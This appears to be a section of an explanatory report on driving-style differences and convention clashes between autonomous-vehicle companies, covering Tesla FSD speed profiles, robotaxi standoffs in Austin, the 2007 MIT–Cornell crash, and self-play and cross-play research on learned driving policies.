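Tesla lets car owners choose the driving style of its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD is a driver-assistance system rather than an ADS in the sense used here, because a person must watch the road and remains responsible. Its settings show how widely one company can vary the style of its software, but not how Tesla's robotaxis drive.

The owner's manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, lists five speed profiles:

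- **Sloth** drives under the speed limit.
- **Chill** prefers slower lanes and rarely changes lane.
- **Standard** drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic.
- **Hurry** drives faster and changes lane more often.
- **Mad Max** drives faster still and changes lane more often than Hurry.

The manual says that speed depends on the profile, but also on posted limits, navigation data, the speed of surrounding vehicles and historical data from other Teslas. It warns that the driver may have to intervene on narrow roads with oncoming cars. Two driverless cars meeting on such a road would have to settle which one reverses.

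Tesla's earlier profiles, offered in 2021 as Chill, Average and Assertive, affected whether the car obeyed the law as well as its pace. InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* reported that Average and Assertive allowed the car to roll through stop signs illegally. Not a Tesla App reported that the choice of profile also changed following distance and acceleration.

Tesla released its Mad Max profile in October 2025, about a week after Sloth. According to Tesla's release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, profiles now have a stronger effect, and more assertive profiles have a higher maximum speed. After drivers reported on social media that Mad Max could exceed speed limits, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for more information. The agency also said that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic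 laws, according to Claims Journal (2025).

NHTSA was already investigating FSD over reports of cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, reported 62 complaints and a deadline of 23 February 2026 for Tesla to answer the agency's questions. In January 2026, Tesla made Sloth the default for new owners. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) suggests that a slower default would build new users' confidence and help with regulators, but this is the website's interpretation.

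### What outsiders have measured

The clearest independent figures on Tesla's speed come from Belgium, where Johanna.be, a group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, drove about 400 km with FSD over three days in July 2026. The system exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h zones tested, with an average speed of 44 km/h, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*. But the screen showed a limit of 50 km/h in 90% of those zones, even where the system had just read a 30 km/h sign correctly. Much of the speeding may therefore have come from using the wrong limit rather than from a faster driving style.

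The Straits Times' *Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026) reports that the same group found FSD courteous to pedestrians and cyclists, often yielding before it had to. It also tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids it. A single scale from timid to aggressive can't describe a car that speeds, yields readily and tries to pass illegally. Tesla had reported in a study that cars using FSD keep pace with surrounding traffic and do not speed excessively. Tesla's findings and the group's could both be true if the surrounding traffic was speeding too.

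Evidence on Tesla's robotaxis is thinner. *Tesla robotaxi videos show speeding, driving into wrong lane* (Trudell and Carlson) describes two passengers' videos from the first day of paid rides in Austin in June 2025. In one, a car reaches 35 mph shortly after a 30 mph sign. In the other, the passenger comments that his car is doing 39 in a 35 zone. On 9 October 2026 NHTSA (2026) opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The agency listed four reports and no crashes, and had not yet decided whether to grant the petition. A person who tested Tesla's FSD for 100 days found that it struggled with school zones and other limits that apply only at certain times (University of Queensland, 2026).

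A fair comparison between companies would put their cars through the same manoeuvres. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, this way and graded it on a scale from ultra-conservative to aggressive. In 120 runs behind another vehicle, Autoware never hit it. While cruising, its smallest time gap to the car ahead had a median of 8.5 seconds, compared with an upper limit of 2.2 seconds for normal driving. At 50 km/h, those gaps are about 118 metres and 31 metres. But its median delay in moving off was 2.0 seconds, at the boundary between the normal and conservative grades.

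Autoware's results suggest how large a mismatch between driving styles could be, though they are not evidence about Waymo or Tesla. A system that leaves a 118-metre gap ahead of it in city traffic constantly gives other cars room to cut in, and a system trained to fill gaps would do so repeatedly.

### Styles that change with each update

Any measurement of style can go out of date with the next software release. If a rival's planner learned before 2025 that Waymos give way at a tied four-way stop, that rule is no longer reliable. Researchers have the same problem. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) uses Waymo's recordings to compare the gaps that human drivers accept in front of a Waymo and in front of other cars. It assumes that automated cars leave large gaps and never contest them. If the recordings predate Waymo's push for assertiveness, the results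 may describe how people treated a less assertive car than today's Waymo.

Updates can also leave several styles in one company's cars at the same time. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* for Model S cars built from 2012 to 2020 still lists the older Chill, Standard and Hurry profiles. When version 14 reached Australia in June 2026, The Driven found four profiles, without Mad Max. A profile may also change while its name stays the same. After one update, a reviewer at Teslarati found that Hurry seemed to go no more than 10 mph over the limit on highways and that neighbouring profiles had become too different from each other. Another company's planner can recognise a Tesla by its shape, but it can't tell from the shape which software version or profile the car is using.

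## What has happened when driverless cars have met on real roads?

Driverless cars from different developers collided twice in a race in 2007 and have since had several standoffs and close passes on public roads. Most information about the public-road encounters comes from short videos or the companies involved. One of the 2007 collisions is much better documented because both teams published what their software was doing in the seconds before the impact.

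### The 2007 Urban Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Urban Challenge on 3 November 2007 at a former air force base in Victorville, California. Eleven driverless cars shared a closed course with cars driven by people, and all had to obey the California traffic code. A DARPA driver in a chase vehicle followed each driverless car and could pause it by radio.

About four and a half hours into the race, MIT's car, Talos, and Cornell's car, Skynet, collided at low speed as both tried to join a larger road. Both cars were only scraped and went on to finish. Engineers from the two teams then went through the logs together. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) lists seven contributing factors, some in each car's software.

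Skynet reached the junction first. Its planner had to keep the car inside a corridor based on the GPS points of the course map, and concrete barriers took up much of that corridor on the bend. Small errors in the laser readings made the way ahead seem closed one moment and open the next, so the car kept braking. A sensor error then put a phantom obstacle in its path for about two seconds, but the effect on the planner's limits lasted long enough for Skynet to classify the lane as blocked. The car switched to its routine for blocked roads and backed up towards the stop line.

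Talos was coming up from behind. A bug had made the lane 3 metres too wide on its internal map, so it drove past Skynet's chase vehicle instead of queuing. Its software did not identify vehicles and only sorted objects into moving and static. An object had to reach 3 metres per second to count as moving, because walls and barriers often seemed to drift as Talos moved. Skynet was stopping and starting at low speed, so it counted as static, and Talos planned a path around it.

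Skynet's way cleared just as Talos pulled out to pass, and Skynet moved off at about 1.5 metres per second. Skynet's planner ignored Talos, which was outside the corridor. Talos then steered right to line up with the road ahead, into the space Skynet was entering. About half a second before the impact, Talos's planner detected that its path was blocked, but it was too late to stop. If Skynet had been moving faster than 3 metres per second, Talos would have given way.

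Fletcher and colleagues attribute the crash to "confounding assumptions across the two vehicles". MIT's speed threshold was a reasonable way to avoid mistaking walls for traffic, and it worked as long as static objects stayed where they were. It failed because Cornell's car kept stopping and starting when its planner couldn't find a path. Two designs that had each coped with hours of traffic failed in combination, but their conventions weren't incompatible, because neither car was acting on an expectation that others would do the same.

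Driving style also contributed to the collision. Both teams had tuned their cars to get into their lane quickly, which suited a qualifying test where the robots had to merge assertively to avoid heavy oncoming traffic. The road at the collision site was one-way, so the cars had no oncoming traffic to avoid, but both still hurried towards the same lane.

The race produced seven collisions or close calls between robots:

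| Time into the race | Cars | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 h | Skynet, XAV-250, Ben | Skynet pulled out to pass a queue and met two oncoming robots, one after the other |
| 1 h 30 min | Ben, Knight Rider | DARPA paused Knight Rider in the lane Ben was moving into, then paused Ben to prevent a crash |
| 2 h | Caroline, Talos | Caroline turned left across Talos's path, and Talos made an emergency stop |
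| 3 h | Caroline, Talos | Caroline crept towards Talos, which treated it as a static object, and they collided |
| 4 h | Odin, Talos | Both set off into a junction, and Talos braked and swerved |
| 4 h 30 min | Skynet, Talos | The MIT–Cornell collision |
| 5 h 20 min | Ben, Talos | Talos turned across Ben's path just as Ben set off |

Talos's close calls with Odin and Ben resemble a clash of conventions more closely than the better-known MIT–Cornell collision does. In both, Talos waited at a junction while the other car approached. Talos estimated how long the other car would take to arrive, and when that car stopped, the estimate became infinite, so Talos treated the junction as free and set off. The other car, which evidently had not stopped to let Talos go, set off too. A human driver could make the same mistake, but would probably look for a wave or a nod first. DARPA's traffic drivers,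 unnerved that they couldn't make eye contact with the robots, watched the robots' front wheels to guess where they would go.

MIT had already found in testing that a first-come rule can fail when a car loses track of who arrived first. During a DARPA visit in June 2007, sensor noise made Talos briefly lose another vehicle at a junction. When the vehicle reappeared, the software gave it a new identification number and treated it as a new arrival, so Talos went ahead of it out of turn.

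Talos was in five of the seven incidents, which may be due as much to the records as to the car. Fletcher and colleagues compiled the list from the race webcast and vehicle logs, so they could have missed a brush between two other teams' cars. They also note that the robots got through many similarly complex situations without trouble. The race shows how two separately built systems can fail together, but it can't be used to estimate how often modern ones do.

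### Google and Delphi in 2015

Nearly eight years later, two companies' test cars tried to change lanes at the same moment on San Antonio Road in Palo Alto, California. Reuters' *Two rival self-driving cars have close call in California* (2015) reported the account of John Absmeier, who directed the Silicon Valley laboratory of the car-parts supplier Delphi and was riding in its Audi. He said that as the Audi prepared to change lanes, a Google Lexus cut it off, and that the Audi had to abort the move and "took appropriate action". Google declined to comment.

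Both companies then disputed the story. A Delphi spokeswoman said the cars never came within a lane's width of each other and had begun their lane changes at the same time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Delphi deny self-driving cars nearly collided* (2015). Google called it an ordinary driving scenario in which both cars did what they were supposed to do. Reuters stood by its report. Gardner Web's *Delphi, Google* adds that Google's car moved over first, and that Delphi's car detected that the lane was occupied and waited for it to clear.

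These accounts differ mainly in what they call the event. In all of them, one car took the lane, the other gave way and the cars did not touch. By the companies' account, two systems unfamiliar with each other handled the meeting successfully. The same thing would happen if both cars started the lane change together and one was slightly quicker, so "cut off" does not necessarily mean that Google's car drove aggressively. Neither company seems to have released the logs, so we can't tell whether Google's car had detected that the Audi was about to change lanes and moved over anyway.

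### The three-way standoff in Austin

In October 2026, pedestrians in Austin filmed a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab stuck together on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. 610 KONA's *3 Austin Texas Cybercabs “Fight” for Position on Busy Street [VIDEO]*, an item from a radio station, dates the scene to 25 October, the weekend of the city's Formula 1 race. The item misspells Waymo as "Waymore", but the date fits, since Herger had posted the video by the next day. He described it as the first three-way showdown on film, after earlier "duels" between two robotaxis.

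World Journal's *誰會讓路？* gives the fullest description. The Waymo and the Cybercab were heading the same way, and the Cybercab was stuck behind a parked car. The Waymo took the middle of the road and met the Zoox coming towards it. The Zoox edged backwards until a parked vehicle blocked it. The Waymo crept after it, even though there now seemed to be enough space to drive past. The video ends before the cars get free.

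凤凰网, citing the person who filmed it, instead reports that the Cybercab reversed to make way and moved back and forth without ending the standoff. Both cars may have reversed, or the two reports may rely on different clips. In both reports, the Waymo kept advancing. None of the accounts quotes Waymo, Zoox or Tesla.

It is still unclear why the Waymo did this. World Journal repeats a commenter's theory that the Waymo mistook the front of the Zoox for its rear and was following it as it would any car ahead. The theory is plausible because a Zoox looks much the same from both ends, and it would explain why the Waymo stayed close instead of steering around. But the video could look the same if the Waymo's planner was assertive and was pressing the Zoox to keep reversing, or if it overestimated the width it needed to pass.

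A Cybercab's movements in a video don't necessarily come from its driving policy, because a remote operator may have been involved. Tesla's safety statistics include crashes in which a remote operator was assisting or controlling the car, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026).

凤凰网 is too confident in treating the standoff as a structural problem rather than a simple malfunction. Its reasoning is that each company's software works independently and the cars cannot negotiate who goes first. But if World Journal's description is right, the Zoox gave way as far as it could. In a game of chicken, it is a good outcome when one car yields and the other goes, and the Waymo should have driven through. The two cars seem to have got stuck because the Waymo didn't use the space it had gained, and a shared rule about priority might not have fixed that.

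### Waymos turning into Teslas' lanes

Another standoff in Austin came to light just over a week later. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relays the account of Chase Dowling, who was riding in the Cybercab. He said a Waymo turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with his car, while a second Waymo came up behind. His photographs show the Cybercab between the two. The article includes no explanation from Waymo.

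If Dowling is right, this was a mistake by one car and had little to do with convention or style. Traffic law already determines which side of the road the Waymo should have been on. The second Waymo made the mistake harder to undo by keeping the Cybercab from backing away, but a human driver waiting behind would have had the same effect.

In October 2026, Tesla published clips of its robotaxis stopping for rivals' cars, on a website presenting its safety report. Infobae (2026) describes one in which a Tesla stops completely in its lane while a Waymo makes an unusually wide right turn and partly enters that lane. In another, filmed at night, a Tesla brakes for an Avride car that joins from the right and comes too close to its path. Neither Waymo nor Avride answered questions from Business Insider. A person may have been driving the Avride car if the clip was filmed in Austin, where Avride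 was still testing with a safety driver at the wheel.

An earlier video from February 2026 shows a Waymo apparently crossing the yellow lines as it turns onto a road in Austin, and an oncoming Tesla robotaxi swerving to avoid it. The explanation in *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo* (Shaikh, 2026) comes from the influencer who shared the video, who said that the Waymo came out at a steeper angle than expected and that the Tesla detected it early. Waymo did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

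In three of these accounts, a Waymo turns into a Tesla's path. The accounts came from Tesla, a Tesla passenger and an influencer who credited the Tesla with avoiding a crash, so they are limited evidence that Waymos take turns too wide. Tesla had no reason to publish clips of Waymos braking for Teslas, and Waymo has the recordings that would show how often that happens. The clips are equally consistent with Waymo's effort to make its cars more assertive and with a few badly executed turns.

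### Standoffs between cars of one company

Some of the best-known failures involve only one company's cars. In 2024, Waymo cars manoeuvring in a San Francisco car park honked at one another, sometimes in the middle of the night, and kept the neighbours awake. Waymo explained that it had recently programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close to them, and that it had not expected this to happen so often in its own car parks. The rule made sense on a street where an inattentive human might back into a Waymo, but not in a car park full of Waymos. Waymo then changed the software.

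In December 2025, Waymo cars touched on a dead-end street in San Francisco and blocked it. A standoff reported from Miami Beach in August 2026 also involved only cars from a single fleet.

A difference in style between companies cannot explain any of these incidents. Cars with the same driving policy can get stuck because both go or both wait when only one should go. They can also run out of room to turn, or misjudge each other's position. A narrow street with parked cars creates all of these difficulties whichever company's cars meet on it. The Austin standoff therefore doesn't prove that Waymo's and Zoox's styles clash, since two Waymos might have become stuck in the same place.

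Comparing failure rates on similar streets would show whether mixing driving styles causes extra failures. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 narrow-street meetings between two Waymos ends in a blockage, and that the rate is the same for two Zooxes. If meetings between a Waymo and a Zoox fail 3 times in 1,000, the mixture accounts for the extra 2. If they also fail once in 1,000, the difference in style adds no failures, even if the mixed failures look strange on video.

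Even if mixed pairs failed more often, the cause might be perception rather than driving style, for example if Waymos really do confuse the front and rear of a Zoox. Researchers could check this by putting a Waymo in front of a Zoox that a person steers remotely, with the Zoox's own driving policy switched off. If the Waymo still followed it backwards, the problem would be how the Waymo perceives a Zoox.

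One company's fleet can contain more than one driving style partway through a software update, which also complicates the comparison. But the company has the logs from both cars and can change both policies. Waymo could stop its cars honking at each other without asking anyone, whereas in the three-way standoff each company directly controlled only one of the three cars.

### Why there is no reliable rate

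Videos can show that a failure is possible, but we can't calculate its rate from them without knowing the total number of failures and encounters. Ten failures would be a rate of 1% in 1,000 encounters, but 0.001% in a million. People rarely post videos of two robotaxis passing each other smoothly, and few will film a standoff on an empty street late at night.

The number of videos can also change for reasons unrelated to driving. The three-way standoff happened while crowds were in town for the race, and several bystanders filmed it, so one event produced multiple clips. If standoffs become familiar, people may stop posting them even if they become more common.

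Companies that operate driverless cars report crashes to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. These reports are more systematic than the accounts of encounters described above, and could in principle show how often two driverless cars collide. None of the accounts includes such a count, so the number of these collisions, particularly between cars from different companies, remains an open question. The incidents above are therefore not a complete list.

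Counting collisions between driverless cars would depend heavily on the written narratives in crash reports, where a company can say that the other vehicle was driverless. Fortune (2026) reported in February that NHTSA's rules let Tesla leave out those narratives as confidential business information. A crash between a Tesla and a Waymo might still be identifiable from Waymo's report, but one between two Teslas could easily go unnoticed. Crash reports would also miss most of the relevant encounters, since a standoff without contact is not a crash.

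Tesla's own safety figures are no substitute. Tesla Mag explains that the company's count of injured people includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made first contact. Tesla left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, sending the SUV's occupant to hospital. That exclusion is reasonable for counting injuries the robotaxi caused by hitting someone, but the count would also leave out any injuries if a robotaxi pushed into a gap and another car ran into it.

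### How often rival cars meet

Without a failure rate, it is still possible to work out how quickly the opportunities for failure grow. Suppose company A's cars make up a fraction a of the traffic and company B's make up a fraction b, and that cars meet at random. The chance that the first car in a pair is A's and the second is B's is a × b. The chance of the reverse order is the same, so:

share of pairings that are cross-company = 2ab

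If each fleet is 1% of traffic, this comes to 2 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 2 pairings in 10,000.

| Fleet A's share of traffic | Fleet B's share of traffic | Cross-company pairings per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2 |
| 2% | 1% | 4 |
| 2% | 2% | 8 |
| 5% | 5% | 50 |
| 10% | 10% | 200 |

Doubling both fleets quadruples the encounters between them, because there are twice as many A cars and each is twice as likely to meet a B car. Three-way encounters like the one in Austin increase even faster. If three fleets are each 1% of traffic, about 6 in every million random groups of three cars will contain one from each. Doubling all three fleets multiplies that number by eight.

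The number of possible pairs of self-driving cars from two different companies has grown greatly since 2015. Google was then testing more than 20 Lexus cars in California and Delphi had two Audis there, according to Reuters, which makes about 40 possible pairs. Jacobs reports in *Tesla's robotaxi vision faces a reality check from Waymo's head start* that Austin had about 200 Waymos and 30 Tesla robotaxis by late 2025, or about 6,000 possible pairs. 凤凰网 puts Waymo's Austin fleet at about 250 in October 2026. Tesla had 970 robotaxis registered across Texas on 25 October. If only 150 of them were in Austin, there would be 37,500 possible pairs with Waymos, more than six times as many as a year earlier.

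Driverless cars from different companies can meet often even if those meetings are a small share of all meetings between cars. In a hypothetical city with 100,000 cars on the road, including 250 Waymos and 150 Teslas, only 7.5 in every million meetings would be between a Waymo and a Tesla. If the city's traffic produced ten million meetings a day, 75 of them would be between a Waymo and a Tesla. If one in 1,000 of those went wrong, the city would have a failure about every two weeks. Doubling both fleets would bring that to one every three or four days, even if neither company's driving had become any worse.

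Real traffic doesn't mix at random, which mostly raises the share of pairings that are cross-company. Robotaxis spend more of the day driving than private cars do, so they make up a larger share of traffic than of vehicles. They also gather in the same places. Suppose two fleets each make up 1% of a city's traffic, but both stay in a central zone that has a tenth of it. Within the zone each fleet is 10% of traffic, so 2% of pairings there are cross-company. If the zone accounts for a tenth of the city's pairings, 20 in 10,000 pairings citywide are cross-company, ten times what random mixing would give. A Formula 1 weekend concentrates robotaxis further, because competing fleets all drive passengers to and from the same circuit.

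## Do separately trained driving systems learn conflicting conventions?

Separately trained driving systems can in principle learn conflicting conventions, but two experiments that mixed policies from different training runs found no clear sign of this. These results are only weak evidence that rival companies' systems would be compatible. In one experiment, the cars drove so badly that they may not have formed any conventions, and in the other, every policy started from human driving. Policies trained without human examples do pick up some habits that differ from human rules.

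### How a training run settles on a side

In self-play, one neural network usually controls every car in a simulation, and each car acts on its own view of the road. The network therefore trains only with copies of itself.

In the unmarked lane from earlier, two oncoming cars can pass if both keep right or both keep left. If a new policy and its copies each keep right with probability q, keeping right is the better choice whenever q is above one half, just as it was among human drivers. If the network's random starting values give q = 0.52, training makes the policy keep right more often, which makes keeping right work even better, and this continues until q is close to 1. A second run that starts at q = 0.48 ends up keeping left.

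The two runs can use the same code, reward and roads, and differ only in their seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. After training, cars from the same run always get past each other, but a car from the first run and a car from the second always block each other.

Researchers look for this problem with cross-play, which means putting policies from separate runs together without further training. It is a test of zero-shot coordination, because the policies have never met. The results form a matrix. Here are the success rates for three runs, two of which settled on the right:

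| | Run 1 (right) | Run 2 (left) | Run 3 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1 (right)** | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| **Run 2 (left)** | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| **Run 3 (right)** | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The self-play scores on the diagonal average 100%, while the other six cells average 33%, a gap of 67 percentage points. A developer who tests a policy only against itself sees only one diagonal cell and can't detect the gap.

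But a small gap doesn't rule out a serious clash. Suppose only 2% of test scenes require the cars to choose a side, and all the policies handle the other 98% perfectly. The average outside the diagonal would then be 98.7% and the gap only 1.3 points, even though runs 1 and 2 still fail every time they have to choose.

### Which road rules appear without human examples

*Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (Pal, Philion and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simulated cars would develop road rules on their own. The cars earned a point for reaching their destination and lost one for colliding or leaving the road, with smaller penalties for slow progress and jerky driving. Each car had a simulated lidar sensor, and all the cars shared one policy.

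The cars learned seven familiar behaviours. They obeyed traffic signals, kept to lanes, mostly left junctions in order of arrival, signalled to cars behind them, formed fast lanes, kept a safe distance and slowed for pedestrians. At a junction copied from a real one, they left in order of arrival about 85% of the time. They kept a safe distance 98.5% of the time, compared with 99.6% for human drivers in recorded traffic.

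Crowding and poor perception mattered most. When there were few cars at a junction, they circled the middle as if it were a roundabout, but when there were eight, they kept to two lanes on the right-hand side. Lanes also became more consistent when the researchers randomly deleted a quarter or half of the lidar readings, although training went badly when they deleted three quarters. A car that can't locate others precisely enough to weave through gaps benefits from knowing where they will probably be.

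Some of the rules were arbitrary, and these are the ones that could clash. On a one-way highway, the faster cars kept to the right and the slower ones to the left, the opposite of the usual practice in the United States. Either arrangement keeps slow cars out of the way, but only if all the cars follow the same one.

Traffic signals are an even clearer case. The simulated cars saw each signal as one of three numbers instead of a colour, so training had to give each number a meaning. Pal and colleagues watched each finished policy to work out which number it treated as red, yellow or green. If runs assigned the meanings at random, two runs would agree on all three only one time in six. For real cars, the law fixes what the colours mean, but nobody has fixed what it means when a car creeps forward on a narrow street. The study shows that self-play can produce conventions, but Pal and colleagues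 did not pair policies from separate runs, so it doesn't show how often those conventions conflict.

### A rule that ignored the stop line

More recent policies drive much better, but they can still miss rules that human drivers take for granted. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, with no human driving data. The cars turned from the correct lane in all but one of 128 test scenes.

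They did much worse on priority. The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line, timed so that the two would collide if neither slowed down. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them, even though the stop line meant that the other car should yield. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed the outcome of only one encounter.

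The cars had a reliable way of settling who went first that hardly depended on the stop line. They could observe each other's position, speed and size, and might have used any of these to decide. The reward did not penalise crossing a stop line, and the other car was always a copy that knew the same private rule, so ignoring the line did not lower a car's reward in training.

A human on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait, but in more than half of these encounters the policy's own convention was for the side-road car to go. The two cars wouldn't necessarily crash, because the policy might brake once it detected that the human wasn't slowing down.

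Sisask and colleagues also tested their policies among unfamiliar drivers, the cars built into the CARLA driving simulator. The policies got blocked in 17% of the test scenarios. Sometimes the cause was a tight turn. Other times, the policy pulled out to pass a vehicle and met one of CARLA's cars coming the other way. Both braked in time, but neither then did anything to resolve the standoff. Two of the collisions happened because the policy didn't yield at a four-way stop. The researchers conclude that their policies relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation.

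These failures are good evidence that a policy can drive well with copies of itself and badly with others. They are weaker evidence that two sophisticated systems would clash, because CARLA's cars are simple and can get stuck on their own.

### What happened when researchers mixed training runs

*Nocturne* (Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the few direct tests of cross-play in driving. Its simulator recreates scenes from Waymo's recordings, such as roundabouts, car parks and junctions without traffic lights. Each car has a 120-degree view, which objects can block, and eight seconds to get where the recorded human driver went.

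The researchers trained five policies that differed only in their seed. They then let one policy drive half the cars and another drive the rest, and ran each pairing on the same 100 scenes. They found no clear sign of incompatible conventions.

The researchers also warned that the policies may have been too weak for conflicting conventions to appear. About 20% of cars hit another vehicle or the edge of the road, and only 72% reached their goals. Performance was worst where cars' paths crossed, which is where conventions would matter most.

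The passing example shows why weak policies can hide a clash. Suppose that one run prefers the right and the other prefers the left, and that each follows its preference equally reliably:

| How often each run follows its own preference | Success in self-play | Success in cross-play | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 58% | 42% | 16 |
| 90% | 82% | 18% | 64 |
| 99% | 98% | 2% | 96 |

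At 50%, neither policy has learned a convention, so changing partners makes no difference. The gap appears only as each policy gets better at driving with copies of itself. A benchmark with many failures in close encounters could therefore show no gap today and a large one after the policies improve.

Nocturne's set-up may also have helped the cars agree. Each car received a target position, speed and heading taken from the recording of a human driver. If that driver had been waiting at a junction when the recording ended, the car could infer from a target speed near zero that it should wait. When Vinitsky and colleagues withheld the target speed in a separate test, the collision rate rose from 20% to 29%. They suggest that the target may have made some scenes easier. Cars from different runs could also have used it to infer who had gone first in real life, so that they didn't need a convention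 of their own.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) used much more capable policies. It started with a policy that imitated human drivers in one city, then adapted it to another by self-play. This raised the Boston policy's success rate in Singapore from 42% to over 90%.

The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds and tested all 25 pairings at 48 saved stages of training across three pairs of cities. Average scores in cross-play (with partners from a different training run) and self-play (with partners from the same run) differed by at most half a percentage point at every stage. In one of the best versions for Singapore, cars reached their goals 94.3% of the time with either kind of partner.

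This is the best evidence against conflicting conventions among capable learned drivers, and it answers the main objection to Nocturne. But five runs of one method are much more alike than two companies' products. The runs had the same reward, simulator and maps, and apparently the same starting policy, all of which differ between Waymo and Tesla. The maps also specified the direction of traffic, so the runs could not produce different conventions about which side of the road to use.

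The averages could also hide a rare clash. Success rates varied between pairings by around one percentage point in the Singapore tests and by several points in some of the other tests. If two policies disagreed only on narrow streets, and what happened there determined 1% of the outcomes, the disagreement would be hard to distinguish from chance.

The language models in the ambulance experiment described earlier did clash, but Hammond and colleagues compared the mismatched pair only with models that had no special training. A better comparison would be two American-trained models together and two Indian-trained models together. If those pairs had also failed often, the cause might have been that the special training made the models worse at the task in general, rather than conflicting conventions.

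The models had also learned from questions and answers about traffic rules, not from driving. A real planner can detect that the other car has started moving the same way and change course within a fraction of a second. Hammond and colleagues say their experiment may not reflect cases with complex sensors or continuous control.

### Can human driving keep different systems compatible?

Rival systems may not develop conflicting conventions, mainly because both have to drive among humans. A policy trained on recorded human driving should pick up human habits. If a company trains its policy some other way, any habit that confuses human drivers should cause trouble in road tests, and engineers can fix it. Two systems that each work well with human drivers should then also work well with each other.

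*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018), by Lerer and Peysakhovich, combines self-play with examples of a group's existing behavior. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) explains that these examples enlarge the existing convention's "basin of attraction", the set of starting points from which training leads to that convention.

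In the passing example, suppose the policy also earns 0.2 points whenever it matches a recorded human, and the humans all keep right. Keeping right then scores q + 0.2 on average, and keeping left scores 1 − q, so keeping right is better whenever q is above 0.4, instead of 0.5. A run that starts at q = 0.45 would have settled on the left without the human examples, but now settles on the right. A run that starts at 0.35 still settles on the left. With a bonus of more than 1 point, every run would settle on the right.

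Developers can also train the policy to imitate humans before starting self-play. If the imitating policy keeps right 95% of the time, self-play starts well within the range of policies that converge on keeping right, and it is very unlikely to leave that range.

Wang and colleagues began with a policy that imitated human driving, and during self-play they penalised the new policy for abandoning actions that were likely under the original. Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky had earlier used a human reference policy in self-play to keep the driving human-like. Wang and colleagues credit their human starting point for the near-perfect match between their five runs. This is plausible, but the match alone doesn't prove it, because the runs also had the same reward and maps. Repeating the test without the human starting point would show how much it contributes.

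A stronger penalty kept the cars' driving more human-like but made them reach their goals less often. A company that cares mainly about completed trips therefore has a reason to weaken the penalty, at least in simulation. How far it could weaken it would depend on whether unusual driving had the same bad consequences in its simulation as in real traffic.

The same researchers also tested their policies among cars that replayed recorded human journeys. The policies succeeded less often than in self-play, which the researchers attribute to lost conventions, such as merging on the assumption that the other driver will make room. However, some of the drop must come from the replayed cars following their recorded paths even when that means hitting a car that a real human would have avoided.

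### Human habits are not all the same

Driving systems that imitate humans can learn conflicting conventions as well as shared ones, because two companies that collect data in different places may copy different local customs.

Wang and colleagues measured how much worse a driving policy trained by imitation performs in a different city. Their Boston-trained policy succeeded in 56% of Boston scenes and 42% of Singapore scenes. In one Singapore scene, two cars using this policy started on the left side of the road, as Singapore's rules require. Each then drifted to the right, as it would have in Boston, and they collided head-on.

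Driving on the other side of the road accounted for little of the overall drop. When the researchers flipped the Singapore maps so that traffic drove on the right, the policy's success rate rose by less than two percentage points. They attribute the rest of the drop to differences such as road layout, lane width and traffic density. An outright clash of conventions can be dramatic and still cause only a small share of a system's failures in an unfamiliar place.

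Human examples also give less guidance in situations that people rarely get into. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two versions of a driving system that start close to the edge of the road. The version trained by imitation drifts off the road, while the version trained by self-play, where policies often get into such positions, slows down and steers back. Standoffs between two driverless cars may be similar. Human drivers usually end a standoff by waving, flashing their lights or getting impatient, so recordings of them contain few examples of what to do when none of this happens. A policy trained on these recordings could even learn to wait for a wave, despite being unable to wave itself.

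### Does practising with many styles help?

Some developers make self-play more robust by varying the cars' driving styles. The best-known example is Gigaflow, a simulator and training method from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025). Sisask and colleagues, who tried to reproduce its results, report that Gigaflow's policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in self-play. It also completed 97% to 99% of its routes on three benchmarks when driving among CARLA's built-in cars, while Sisask and colleagues' best policy completed 67% to 84%.

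Gigaflow therefore shows that self-play doesn't always make a policy dependent on driving among its own copies. But CARLA's cars aren't a rival company's product, and a policy can do well among them without resolving many difficult conflicts over who goes first.

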